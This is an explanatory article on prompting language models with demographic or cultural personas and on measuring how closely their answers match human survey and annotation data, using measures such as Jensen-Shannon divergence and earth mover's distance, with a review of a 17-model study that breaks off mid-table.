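# How cultural and sociodemographic persona results from language models depend on model, size and dataset

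## Prompting a language model to answer as a group or a culture

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. It writes by picking one token after another. The probabilities depend on the preceding text, so a different opening gives different answers. Since about 2022, researchers have used this to make a model answer as a particular kind of person would. They put a description of the person, called a persona, in the prompt (the text they send to the model), then ask a survey question or ask for a rating. The technique is called sociodemographic prompting when the persona lists attributes such as gender, race, age or education, and cultural prompting when it names a country or a culture.

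Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, compared 17 models on seven datasets. They found that how close the answers came to those of real people varied widely with the type of model, its size and the dataset.

One reason to prompt a model this way is to save money. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed "silicon samples", simulated respondents on whom social scientists could test questions before paying human respondents. One of their studies cost $29 to run. Market researchers have taken up the idea. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that reproduced people's purchase-intent rankings across 57 product surveys at about 90% of the reliability of a repeated human survey.

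Other researchers want a model to rate text as a particular group would. Developers now use models as judges in place of paid human annotators, and because a quality like offensiveness has no single correct score, it matters whose scores the judge reproduces. Still others audit the models themselves. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories to see whose values the models' answers resembled, and whether naming a country in the prompt would correct the bias.

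### From persona to score

In one prompt, Beck and colleagues asked a language model how a White woman aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree and liberal politics, would rate the toxicity of a forum comment complaining of a welfare state that "propagates an underclass of unskilled parasites". The comment comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, for which Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) gathered 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and had 17,280 people in the United States rate them. The prompt lists five permitted answers, from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic", then gives the comment and ends with "Toxicity:" so that the model supplies the rating. The same prompt without the persona gives the unconditioned baseline.

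For open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect, Beck and colleagues appended each of the five possible answers to the prompt and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. For closed models, they matched the generated text to a label. Both methods record only the chosen label, so they don't distinguish a model that gives "very toxic" a probability of 51% from one that gives it 100%.

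Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, kept the probabilities instead. They labelled the five options A to E, took the model's next-token probability for each letter, and rescaled the five probabilities to sum to one. They compared the resulting distribution with a reference distribution, which shows how the ratings of real members of the group spread over the same options. Four men and four women had rated the offensiveness of one item, a profane comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies.

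| Source of the rating | A (not offensive at all) | B | C | D | E (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B, no persona | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama 70B, man persona | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama 70B, woman persona | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The last step is an alignment score, a similarity between 0 and 1 that falls as probability sits further along the scale from where the humans put it. The man persona scores 0.91 against the men and the woman persona 0.67 against the women. The same arithmetic gives the model without a persona about 0.76 and 0.64. So the persona brought the model roughly 0.15 closer to the men and only about 0.04 closer to the women, although the woman persona changed the answer far more, from mostly D to mostly A. A big change in the answer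 is no sign of a big gain in accuracy. (It is also worth remembering that "the women" here are four people.)

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a chat model from Anthropic whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no persona, the model put 67.3% of its probability on "Depends on the situation" and 0.8% on "Morally unacceptable". When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability of "Morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, and the accompanying text cited Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values.

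About 31% of actual Russians chose "unacceptable", so the baseline was about 30 points too low and the persona answer about 43 points too high. Another 42.1% chose "Morally acceptable", to which the prompted model gave only 0.5%. Across the whole set of questions, however, the Russian prompt made the model's answers more similar to Russia's than to those of other countries. An improved average can therefore hide individual questions on which the model overshoots into stereotype.

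### Default answers, persona answers and cultural knowledge

The phrase "cultural alignment" tends to cover a model's default answers, its answers under a persona, and sometimes the accuracy of its answers to factual questions about a culture. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

A model's default answers are those it gives without being told whom to imitate. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with six countries on scores for cultural values. Five of the eight were closest to the United States. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were close to Iran, Mistral Large was close to none of the six, and the models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were furthest from China. Studies elicit default answers differently. Durmus and colleagues sent only the question, whereas Tao and colleagues began with "You are an average human being" and averaged over ten rewordings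 of that line for all but the oldest model.

Even when a model's default answers are close to a country's values, prompting it to answer as someone from that country can move them further away. Tao and colleagues placed models and countries on a two-dimensional map of values and measured the distance between them. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland by default, but 2.43 away when prompted to answer as someone born and living there. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Cultural prompting reduced GPT-4o's distance from 71% of countries, but Finland, which had the least room for improvement, was among the countries where the distance grew most.

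Questions about cultural knowledge have right answers, unlike questions about opinions. *BLEnD* (2024) tests factual knowledge of everyday life in 16 countries and regions, and a model could do well on it without adjusting its opinions to the culture. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) cites work by Kharchenko and coauthors in which models recognised that countries differ in values but seldom adjusted their answers to those differences.

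*The Culture Within* (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on situations from many countries, using both multiple-choice and free-text answers. The multiple-choice scores overstated how well the models did in free text. Naming the country raised the share of culturally fitting free-text answers by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points, compared with 5.7 to 11.4 for multiple choice. The models seem to have had cultural knowledge that they did not use until the prompt named the country, though naming it did not reliably overcome their defaults.

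### Parameters, model families and tuning

In the name "Llama 70B", Llama is the model family and 70B means the model has 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Models in a family come from one developer, share an architecture and a training recipe, and mostly differ in size. A researcher can therefore learn something about the effect of size by comparing the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. If the comparison is between Llama and Google's Gemma, the training data, recipe and developer all differ as well.

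A model's name may not show whether it is a base model, trained only to continue text, or an instruction-tuned one, trained further to follow instructions, often using people's judgments of its answers. The difference matters a great deal for persona work because a base model continues a document in which a certain person might be speaking, while a tuned model follows a request to imitate that person. Tuning also tends to concentrate probability on one option, which is a problem when the goal is to reproduce a spread of opinion. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore tested 11 models in both forms, within a set of 23 that ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters.

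### The human answers

Model answers are compared with two kinds of human data. One kind is annotation datasets, which contain ratings of texts and record who gave each rating. In the toxicity collection, every comment has five ratings, and Kumar and colleagues found some disagreement on 85% of the comments. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, which has 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people whose sex, age and race match the US population. Its tasks include rating offensiveness and politeness.

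Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. The differences were modest, with Black and Asian raters about 0.18 points apart on a five-point scale. Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men and women. Yet for the comment in the table above, which comes from this dataset, Llama gave very different answers under the two gender personas. One item is limited evidence, but it shows that a persona can create a group difference that the human data do not contain.

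Surveys record opinions, usually from many more people per question than annotation datasets have per item. The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981 and has covered over 120 countries; its eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page. The wave used in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) has more than 1,000 questionnaires from each of 66 countries and regions. By comparison, POPQUORN has fewer than nine offensiveness ratings per comment, even before they are divided by race or age.

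The Integrated Values Surveys combine the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They include 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice. Tao and colleagues used only the ten questions that define the map on which Finland and Jordan appear. Durmus and colleagues' dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, is much broader, with 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's global polls and 353 from the World Values Survey.

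The Values Survey Module, by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, is a short questionnaire that yields scores on six dimensions, such as individualism. Its page restricts it to comparing samples from two or more societies that match in everything but culture, and rules out using it on individuals or a single group. A model's default answers are a single set with no matched sample, so comparing them with published country scores goes beyond the permitted use.

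### Two early answers

The field's founding studies seem to contradict each other. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, they wrote a first-person backstory from up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. They then measured how likely the model was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican or the Democratic candidate, and did the same for the 2012 and 2020 elections.

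The model's predictions closely matched the real votes, with correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for the three elections. The match was nearly as good in most subgroups, but among pure independents the correlation was 0.31 in 2012 and 0.02 in 2020, when the model got 53% of them right, hardly better than chance. This is less surprising given that the backstory included party identification, which largely predicts how a strong Republican will vote but doesn't help predict the vote of a pure independent.

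Another of their studies is harder to dismiss because it covered more than votes. The model received eleven of a person's interview answers and had to supply the twelfth. The links between answers were about as strong as in the human data. Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity. They claimed it only for US politics and wanted researchers to establish it separately for each model and topic.

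In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the distributions of answers from nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with those of 60 US demographic groups. They used 1,498 questions from Pew's US polls, on topics such as guns and family life. By default, every model was further from the overall US public than any of the 60 groups was. The base models matched moderate and lower-income people best, while OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards liberal, educated and well-off people. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option.

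They then tried to steer the models towards 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions. The prompt named the group in the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biography, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member of it. For each question they counted whichever prompt worked best, and even so the gains were modest. All but one of the models moved somewhat closer to the groups' opinions, but mostly by a similar amount for each group, so the groups a model had represented badly were still represented less well than the others.

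Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used, is also among the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, so much of the contradiction must come from something other than the choice of models. The two teams set different tests, and a model can pass the first team's test but fail the second's. Argyle and colleagues supplied a detailed backstory and predicted a choice between two candidates, while Santurkar and colleagues named a single trait and asked for the full spread of opinion on hundreds of questions.

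These models are now outdated, but findings still conflict. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a review of 25 studies with mixed findings. It also cites a 2026 test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03 to 0.52, though results varied widely between questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ask whether cultural alignment is a property of the model or a result of how researchers test for it. It is also unclear whether reported results for demographic personas apply to language models in general or only to one model on one dataset.

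## How differences between personas, models and datasets are measured

Whether a persona appears to help can depend on which measure a study reports, because the measures assess different things. Beck and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, to label the stance of news texts on global warming. When they added personas, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.69 and cross-entropy worsened from 0.86 to 0.89, but Jensen-Shannon divergence improved from 0.18 to 0.15.

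### Changed labels and correct labels

The prediction-change rate needs no human data. Beck and colleagues ran each text with five personas, took the most common of the five labels, and counted how often it differed from the label the model gave without a persona. This method misses some changes, because a text counts as unchanged if two personas change the label and three don't.

A high change rate shows that personas affect a model's output, but not that they make it more accurate. Personas changed 83.6% of the toxicity labels given by Dolly-V2, a small open model, and its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They changed 89.9% of its sentiment labels, and accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.12, still worse than random guessing. Across all their experiments, Beck and colleagues found no significant correlation between the change rate and the improvement in performance (a rank correlation of -0.16,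 p = 0.08).

Rewording the toxicity question, without adding a persona, changed 19% of InstructGPT's labels, more than the 17.3% changed by race, the most influential persona attribute. A persona's change rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the effect of rewording. The noise-to-signal ratio is one way to make this comparison.

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the human one, so a model can score well by repeating the most common label. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct) and recall (the share of texts with that human label that the model labelled correctly).

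Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters, one of the smallest models Beck and colleagues tested, had an accuracy of 0.61 on toxicity, against InstructGPT's 0.48. But its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the five labels, was only 0.17, against InstructGPT's 0.27. That is barely above the 0.15 that a program would get if it gave every text the same label and was right 61% of the time, because its F1 would be 0.76 on that label and zero on the other four.

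Both measures also assume that each text has one correct label, usually the majority's. If three raters call a comment toxic and two don't, a model that labels it toxic with complete certainty gets a perfect score. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that instead scored systems on predicting each rater's label and, separately, the distribution of ratings. The choice of measure can affect how systems rank. In an earlier round, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a team that had ignored disagreement in training came 13th by F1 and six places lower by cross-entropy.

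### Comparing distributions

Write $q_k$ for the share of a group that chose option $k$, and $p_k$ for the probability the model gave it. Cross-entropy is

$$CE(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k.$$

Cross-entropy grows when the model gives a low probability to answers that people actually chose. Its minimum is the entropy of the human answers, $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, which measures how evenly they are spread over the options. If a group splits evenly between two options, a model that reproduces the split exactly still scores 0.69, while a perfect prediction for a unanimous group scores 0. Differences in cross-entropy between groups or datasets therefore partly reflect how much the people in them disagreed.

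Subtracting the minimum leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. It is asymmetric, and according to *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025), swapping the human and model distributions could reverse a conclusion. It is also infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

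$$JSD(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Some studies, including *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), use its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, and abbreviate it the same way. A divergence of 0.25 is a distance of 0.5, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

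This may explain part of the conflict over InstructGPT. The model gave one label per text without a persona but could give several with five personas, and a range of labels overlaps more easily with a range of human ratings. When Beck and colleagues added personas, all three Dolly-V2 models lost accuracy on average across the seven datasets but improved on Jensen-Shannon divergence.

None of these measures accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group picks point 2 on a five-point scale, one model puts all its probability on point 3, and another puts all of it on point 5. The first model is closer, but Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 for both because neither prediction overlaps with the human answers.

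Earth Mover's Distance, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance, does use the order. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth along the scale and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. Let $F_k$ be the model's cumulative probability at point $k$, meaning the total for that point and all those below it, and let $G_k$ be the same total for the human answers. For a scale with $K$ points,

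$$EMD(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_k - G_k|.$$

Each difference is the amount of probability that has to move between points $k$ and $k+1$. The sum stops at $K-1$ because both cumulative probabilities are 1 at the last point, so their difference there is zero.

The largest possible distance is $K-1$, when the two distributions sit at opposite ends. Dividing by it gives the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues used for opinion polls and Occhipinti and colleagues for ratings of text:

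$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{EMD(p,q)}{K-1}.$$

In the example, the prediction on point 3 is one step away, so $s$ is 0.75. The prediction on point 5 is three steps away, so $s$ is 0.25.

This division matters when comparing datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues reported undivided distances, and random predictions scored 1.54 on their six-point sarcasm scale and 3.35 on their eleven-point paraphrase scale. These scores make the paraphrase task look about twice as hard, but dividing them by the scales' ranges, 5 and 10, gives 0.31 and 0.34.

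EMD still treats every step between adjacent options as equal, even if people don't see the gap between "slightly" and "moderately" as the same size as the gap between "very" and "extremely". It also requires the options to have an order. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the calculation and compared them separately, and they placed a final hedging option such as "About the same" at the mean of the others. For questions with unordered options, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) instead uses total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences $|p_k - q_k|$.

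The conditioning effect compares the model with itself. If $p_\emptyset$ is its distribution without a persona, then

$$\Delta s = s(p,q) - s(p_\emptyset,q).$$

Both scores use the same text and the same human reference, so a positive value means the persona brought the model closer to the group.

### The offensiveness example worked through

The choice of measure matters a lot when comparing groups. For example, four men and four women rated the profane comment about laws on women's bodies on a scale from A to E. The number of people who chose each rating, in order from A to E, was (0, 2, 2, 0, 0) for the men and (2, 0, 1, 0, 1) for the women. If A is scored as 0, B as 0.25 and so on up to 1 for E, both groups have a mean rating of 0.375, even though the men all chose B or C while the women's ratings ranged from A to E.

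The first step towards $s$ is to add up the probabilities from left to right.

| Cumulative probability | up to A | up to B | up to C | up to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 70B, no persona | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B, man persona | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B, woman persona | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

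The man persona differs from the men by 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to an EMD of 0.35. The similarity $s$ is then 1 - 0.35/4, or about 0.91. The woman persona differs from the women by 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25, which gives an EMD of 1.30 and an $s$ of about 0.67. Without a persona, the model's EMD is 0.97 from the men and 1.45 from the women, so $s$ is about 0.76 and 0.64. Calculated from the unrounded $s$ values, $\Delta s$ is +0.155 for the man persona and +0.0375 for the woman persona.

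The other measures, computed from the same numbers, give a different picture. Each cell shows the value without the persona and then with it.

| Measure | Man persona against the men | Woman persona against the women |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | D → B | D → A |
| Is that one of the group's commonest answers? | no → yes | no → yes |
| Gap between mean ratings (0 is best) | 0.24 → 0.01 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
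| Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 is best) | 0.40 → 0.15 | 0.66 → 0.31 |
| Alignment score $s$ (1 is best) | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.67 |

The two personas did equally well when measured by the change rate and by whether the top answer matches. The woman persona improved the model more than the man persona did when measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but about a quarter as much when measured by earth mover's distance (EMD). It made the model worse when measured by the mean rating.

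The woman persona moved most of the probability to A, which lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence because half the women had chosen A. EMD also takes into account the distance to the woman who answered E, four steps away. The mean shows only that the model went from rating the comment too offensive to rating it far too inoffensive. EMD is the best single measure for ordered ratings, but it helps to report the mean as well. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of simulated business decisions, goes further by dividing the gap into differences in mean and spread.

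Another useful measure is how far the persona moved the model in any direction. Wedgwood and colleagues call this distance between the model's answers with and without the added wording the shift magnitude. In the example, the man persona moved the model by 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale and the woman persona moved it by 0.57. The woman persona therefore moved the model more than twice as far but produced only about a quarter of the gain. The gain cannot exceed the shift, because a model cannot get closer to a group by more than it has moved.

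The pattern holds for newer models. Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Asking the models to answer as a person from a given country moved their answers by 0.19 to 0.22 on average, but brought them only 0.02 to 0.06 closer to that country's answers, because most of the movement either was not toward those answers or went past them.

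### Scores that a model gets for nothing

A model that put 20% on each of the five options, whatever the input, would score an $s$ of 0.85 against the four women, far better than Llama with the woman persona. It would score about 0.78 against the men, a little better than Llama with no persona. A flat prediction is never very far from any distribution of answers, and it is especially close to the distribution of a group whose answers are spread out.

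Alignment measures can make a model appear to favour some groups. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applied the measures of Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al. to large base and instruction-tuned models. How well a model matched a group correlated highly with the entropy of that group's answers. A ranking of groups by how well a model represents them may therefore largely reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread. An easy check is to compare the model with a flat prediction, which gives every answer the same probability. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) used a flat prediction as its chance level.

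Small groups cause the opposite problem. Suppose a large population would split evenly between B and C, and a model predicts this split. If the dataset has only one rater from this group, the reference is entirely B or entirely C, and the perfect prediction scores 0.875. With four raters, it would score 0.95 on average. The difference is about twice the woman persona's $\Delta s$ and comes entirely from the number of raters. Because $\Delta s$ uses the same reference twice, some of this effect cancels out, but the noise from having so few raters remains.

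Occhipinti and colleagues used two controls. In density matching, they kept one random rating per group for each text, rebuilt the references from those single ratings, and averaged the results over 20 draws, so that no group benefited from having more raters. The second control, mode accuracy, credits the model only if its most probable option is also the group's most common answer, so a flat prediction gains nothing. Many of the gaps they had found between groups in base models shrank under both controls. Mode accuracy is too crude to use alone, as the woman persona shows, but an effect that appears in $s$ and disappears under both controls is probably due to spread.

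Even a score free of these problems needs a baseline. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found a total variation distance of 0.49 between the labels of a group of models and those of human annotators. The distance was 0.45 among the human annotators and 0.75 for randomised labels, so the models were nearly as close to the humans as the humans were to each other. Santurkar and colleagues used political disagreement as the baseline and found that, on most topics, the models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

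A relative comparison can also make a model look better than it is. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models that simulated a survey of security experts looked close to the humans on a pairwise similarity score, but a chi-square measure, which penalises absolute differences in how many people chose each option, showed large mismatches for most of the models.

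### Token probabilities and written answers

All the distributional measures need a distribution from the model, and there are several ways to get one. Occhipinti and colleagues used the probabilities of the five answer letters, rescaled to sum to 100%. Rescaling always gives a complete distribution, so it could hide the fact that a model was about to refuse and had put only 1% of its probability on the letters. They ruled this out by checking the letters' total probability before rescaling, which was at least 96.7% in every base model and 99.7% in every instruction-tuned one. They did not check whether the models would have given the same answers in full written responses.

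*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) simulated 32 million survey answers with ten open models and eight ways of obtaining an answer. It reversed the order of the options, swapped full text for letters, and measured whether each simulated person still gave the same answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 when the answer was taken from first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write out one of the permitted options.

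The method of getting answers from the model also affected accuracy. For votes in the 2017 German election, having the model write out an option raised macro-F1 by 0.24 over using first-token probabilities. For a set of US questions about social change, it made no significant difference. Asking the model to state a probability for every option worked best for reproducing a group's distribution of answers. If a study reads probabilities from one model and text from another, an effect of the method could easily be mistaken for a difference between the models.

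For closed models, researchers often estimate answer probabilities by repeating the question and counting the answers. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, asks each question five times, so every estimated probability is a multiple of 0.2. Missing answers also make models harder to compare. In the country-persona condition, Wedgwood and colleagues recovered answers to 96.9% of questions from GPT-5.4 but only 86.1% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two models' average scores cover somewhat different questions.

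### Averages and mixed-effects models

If a persona brings a model 0.03 closer to one group and moves it 0.03 further from another, its average effect is zero. Occhipinti and colleagues found nearly this pattern in instruction-tuned models, and saw it only because they computed $\Delta s$ for each group. Averaging over texts has a similar flaw, because the group with the most ratings dominates the result. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore averaged within each combination of model, prompt type, task and group, then weighted all combinations equally.

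Averages over models are harder to repair, because models differ in several ways at once. The largest model Beck and colleagues tested was OpenAI's, so a simple comparison of large and small models is also a comparison of OpenAI with other developers. A mixed-effects model is a regression that tries to separate these influences. Leaving out their terms for the length of the text and the prompt, the one Beck and colleagues fitted to correct and incorrect labels has this form:

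$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \text{family} + \text{size} + \text{task} + \text{persona} + \text{persona}\times(\text{family, size, task}) + u_{\text{dataset}}$$

$P$ is the probability that the label is correct, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of its odds. The family, size and task terms describe how accurate a model is in general. The persona term is the effect of adding a persona in the reference case. The interactions, marked with ×, matter most here and show how that effect differs between families, sizes and tasks. If the interaction for one family is 0.7, adding a persona multiplies the odds of a correct label by about twice as much in that family as in the reference family, at the same size and on the same task.

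The last term, $u_{\text{dataset}}$, is a random effect that gives each dataset its own level of difficulty and assumes these levels follow a normal distribution. Without it, the regression would treat 1,000 texts from one dataset as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about a task, even though they share a source, a set of raters and a labelling scheme.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models with better language skills also match a population's values better. They used Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's turbo series in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Their regression gives each model its own starting level. It also uses interactions to give each combination of family and language its own slope, because a single slope would average out differences between the families. In the Gemma family, alignment rose with language ability in all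 four languages. In the OpenAI family, the relationship was negative or indistinguishable from zero in every language except English.

They also included each model's self-consistency, which is how closely its answers agreed across different wordings of the same question. A model can seem to become better aligned just because its answers become less erratic. Self-consistency predicted alignment better than language ability did.

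The regression cannot separate the effects of factors that the study did not vary separately. InstructGPT appeared in only one size, so its family estimate depends on the assumption that size has the same effect in every family. When Beck and colleagues predicted individual raters' labels, they had only one dataset per task, so they could not separate the effect of the toxicity task from the effect of its dataset and had to drop the dataset term. Their regression also has no term for the individual text, although every model labelled the same texts, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. It has no term for the group in the persona either, so it can estimate whether personas help a model family but not which groups they help.

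## The first large comparison, with 17 models and seven datasets

Most early studies of sociodemographic prompting tried a few models on a few tasks. When their results conflicted, nobody could tell whether the model, the task or the prompt was responsible. Beck and colleagues ran every model on every dataset with the same kind of persona, and their comparison appeared at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, in March 2024. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and are long obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the study still shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a persona from the effects of model size, model family, dataset and wording.

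### Models, texts and personas

The 17 models belong to six families. Flan-T5 and Tk-Instruct are tuned versions of Google's T5, and each comes in five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Dolly-V2 comes in three sizes (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion) and OPT-IML in two (1.3 and 30 billion). The other two families have one model each, Flan-UL2 with 20 billion parameters and InstructGPT with 175 billion. Since ten of the 17 models are versions of T5, any average over the models depends heavily on that architecture.

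All the models are instruction-tuned. OPT-IML's tuning data covered 1,991 tasks, Flan-T5's 1,836 and Tk-Instruct's 1,616, while Dolly-V2's contained only 15,000 examples in seven categories. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT with human feedback on its answers.

Beck and colleagues drew 1,000 texts at random from each of seven English datasets. The last column below gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the human raters agreed. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

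| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum toxicity | comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | five degrees of toxicity | 0.13 |
| News toxicity (Jigsaw) | comments on news articles | yes, no | 0.46 |
| Gab hate speech | posts from the network Gab | yes, no | 0.25 |
| Twitter hate speech | tweets | racism, sexism, both, neither | 0.59 |
| Tweet stance (SemEval) | tweets on contentious subjects | favour, against, none | 0.58 |
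| Climate stance | US news texts on global warming | agree, neutral, disagree | 0.33 |
| Age sentiment | tweets and blog texts about age | five degrees, negative to positive | 0.11 |

Some of these differences in agreement come from how the datasets were made. The tweet-stance dataset excludes texts on which fewer than 60% of raters agreed. For the forum-toxicity data, Kumar and colleagues instead sought comments likely to divide raters. They scored comments with an automatic toxicity classifier, ran a pilot to find which scores went with the most disagreement, and took half their comments from the range between 0.5 and 0.8.

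Each persona combined gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, and each text got five personas. In the forum-toxicity and age-sentiment datasets, the personas were the profiles of the people who had rated that text. The other five datasets don't record who the raters were, so Beck and colleagues used profiles from the forum-toxicity data.

### How many labels changed

The published change rates run from 0% to 89.9%. For each model and dataset, they are the rates under whichever persona changed the most labels, either the full profile or a single attribute. The age-sentiment data alone cover the whole range:

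| Family | Change rate on age sentiment, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (80M, 250M, 780M, 3B, 11B) | 2.3%, 28.6%, 38.2%, 72.3%, 64.0% |
| Tk-Instruct (80M, 250M, 780M, 3B, 11B) | 0.0%, 23.3%, 7.0%, 77.7%, 46.2% |
| OPT-IML (1.3B, 30B) | 37.9%, 28.5% |
| Dolly-V2 (2.8B, 6.9B, 12B) | 89.9%, 64.9%, 19.6% |

Conclusions about model size depend on which model family is tested. Larger Flan-T5 models responded more to personas, at least up to 3 billion parameters, while larger Dolly-V2 models responded less. OPT-IML followed the same pattern as Dolly-V2, and its larger version changed fewer labels than its smaller one on six of the seven datasets.

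Beck and colleagues also looked for texts whose label changed in every model, to learn what makes a text sensitive to personas in general. They found none, and took this as evidence that the choice of model matters a great deal. It probably does, but the search was almost certain to find nothing, because some models rarely or never changed a label. Tk-Instruct 80M changed no labels on age sentiment, and Flan-T5 80M changed none on climate stance, so no text in those datasets could have qualified. On Twitter hate speech, one Dolly-V2 model changed about three labels in a thousand.

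The full profile changed the most labels in 63% of the combinations of model and dataset. In the rest, a single attribute changed more labels than the profile that contained it, which would be unexpected if the models were combining the attributes into one description of a person. Race had the largest effect for seven of the 17 models on Gab hate speech. Political affiliation had the largest effect for InstructGPT on age sentiment, where it changed 36.6% of the labels.

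The variation in a model's answers between personas correlated very weakly with disagreement among human raters on the same texts (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.07, which was statistically significant). *How (Not) to Use Sociodemographic Information for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, nevertheless recommended using personas to find texts that annotators would disagree about. The best model at this, Flan-T5 11B, had an average F1 of 0.62. Predicting disagreement for every text would achieve the same F1 on a dataset where raters disagreed about 45% of the texts, and raters disagreed about a far larger share of the forum comments. The abstract of the published version omits the recommendation and advises care in using personas for annotation.

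### Accuracy with and without personas

The paper's main text gives accuracy for the two best models, InstructGPT and OPT-IML 30B. Both became more accurate on toxicity and sentiment but less accurate on stance. OPT-IML had the largest gain, from 0.27 to 0.35 on age sentiment. The average results for all 17 models, calculated from the accuracies in an appendix, are less favourable. The table below shows the changes in percentage points, and its last column leaves out models whose accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places.

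| Dataset | InstructGPT | OPT-IML 30B | Average of all 17 | Models that gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum toxicity | +3 | +5 | -5.6 | 6 / 10 |
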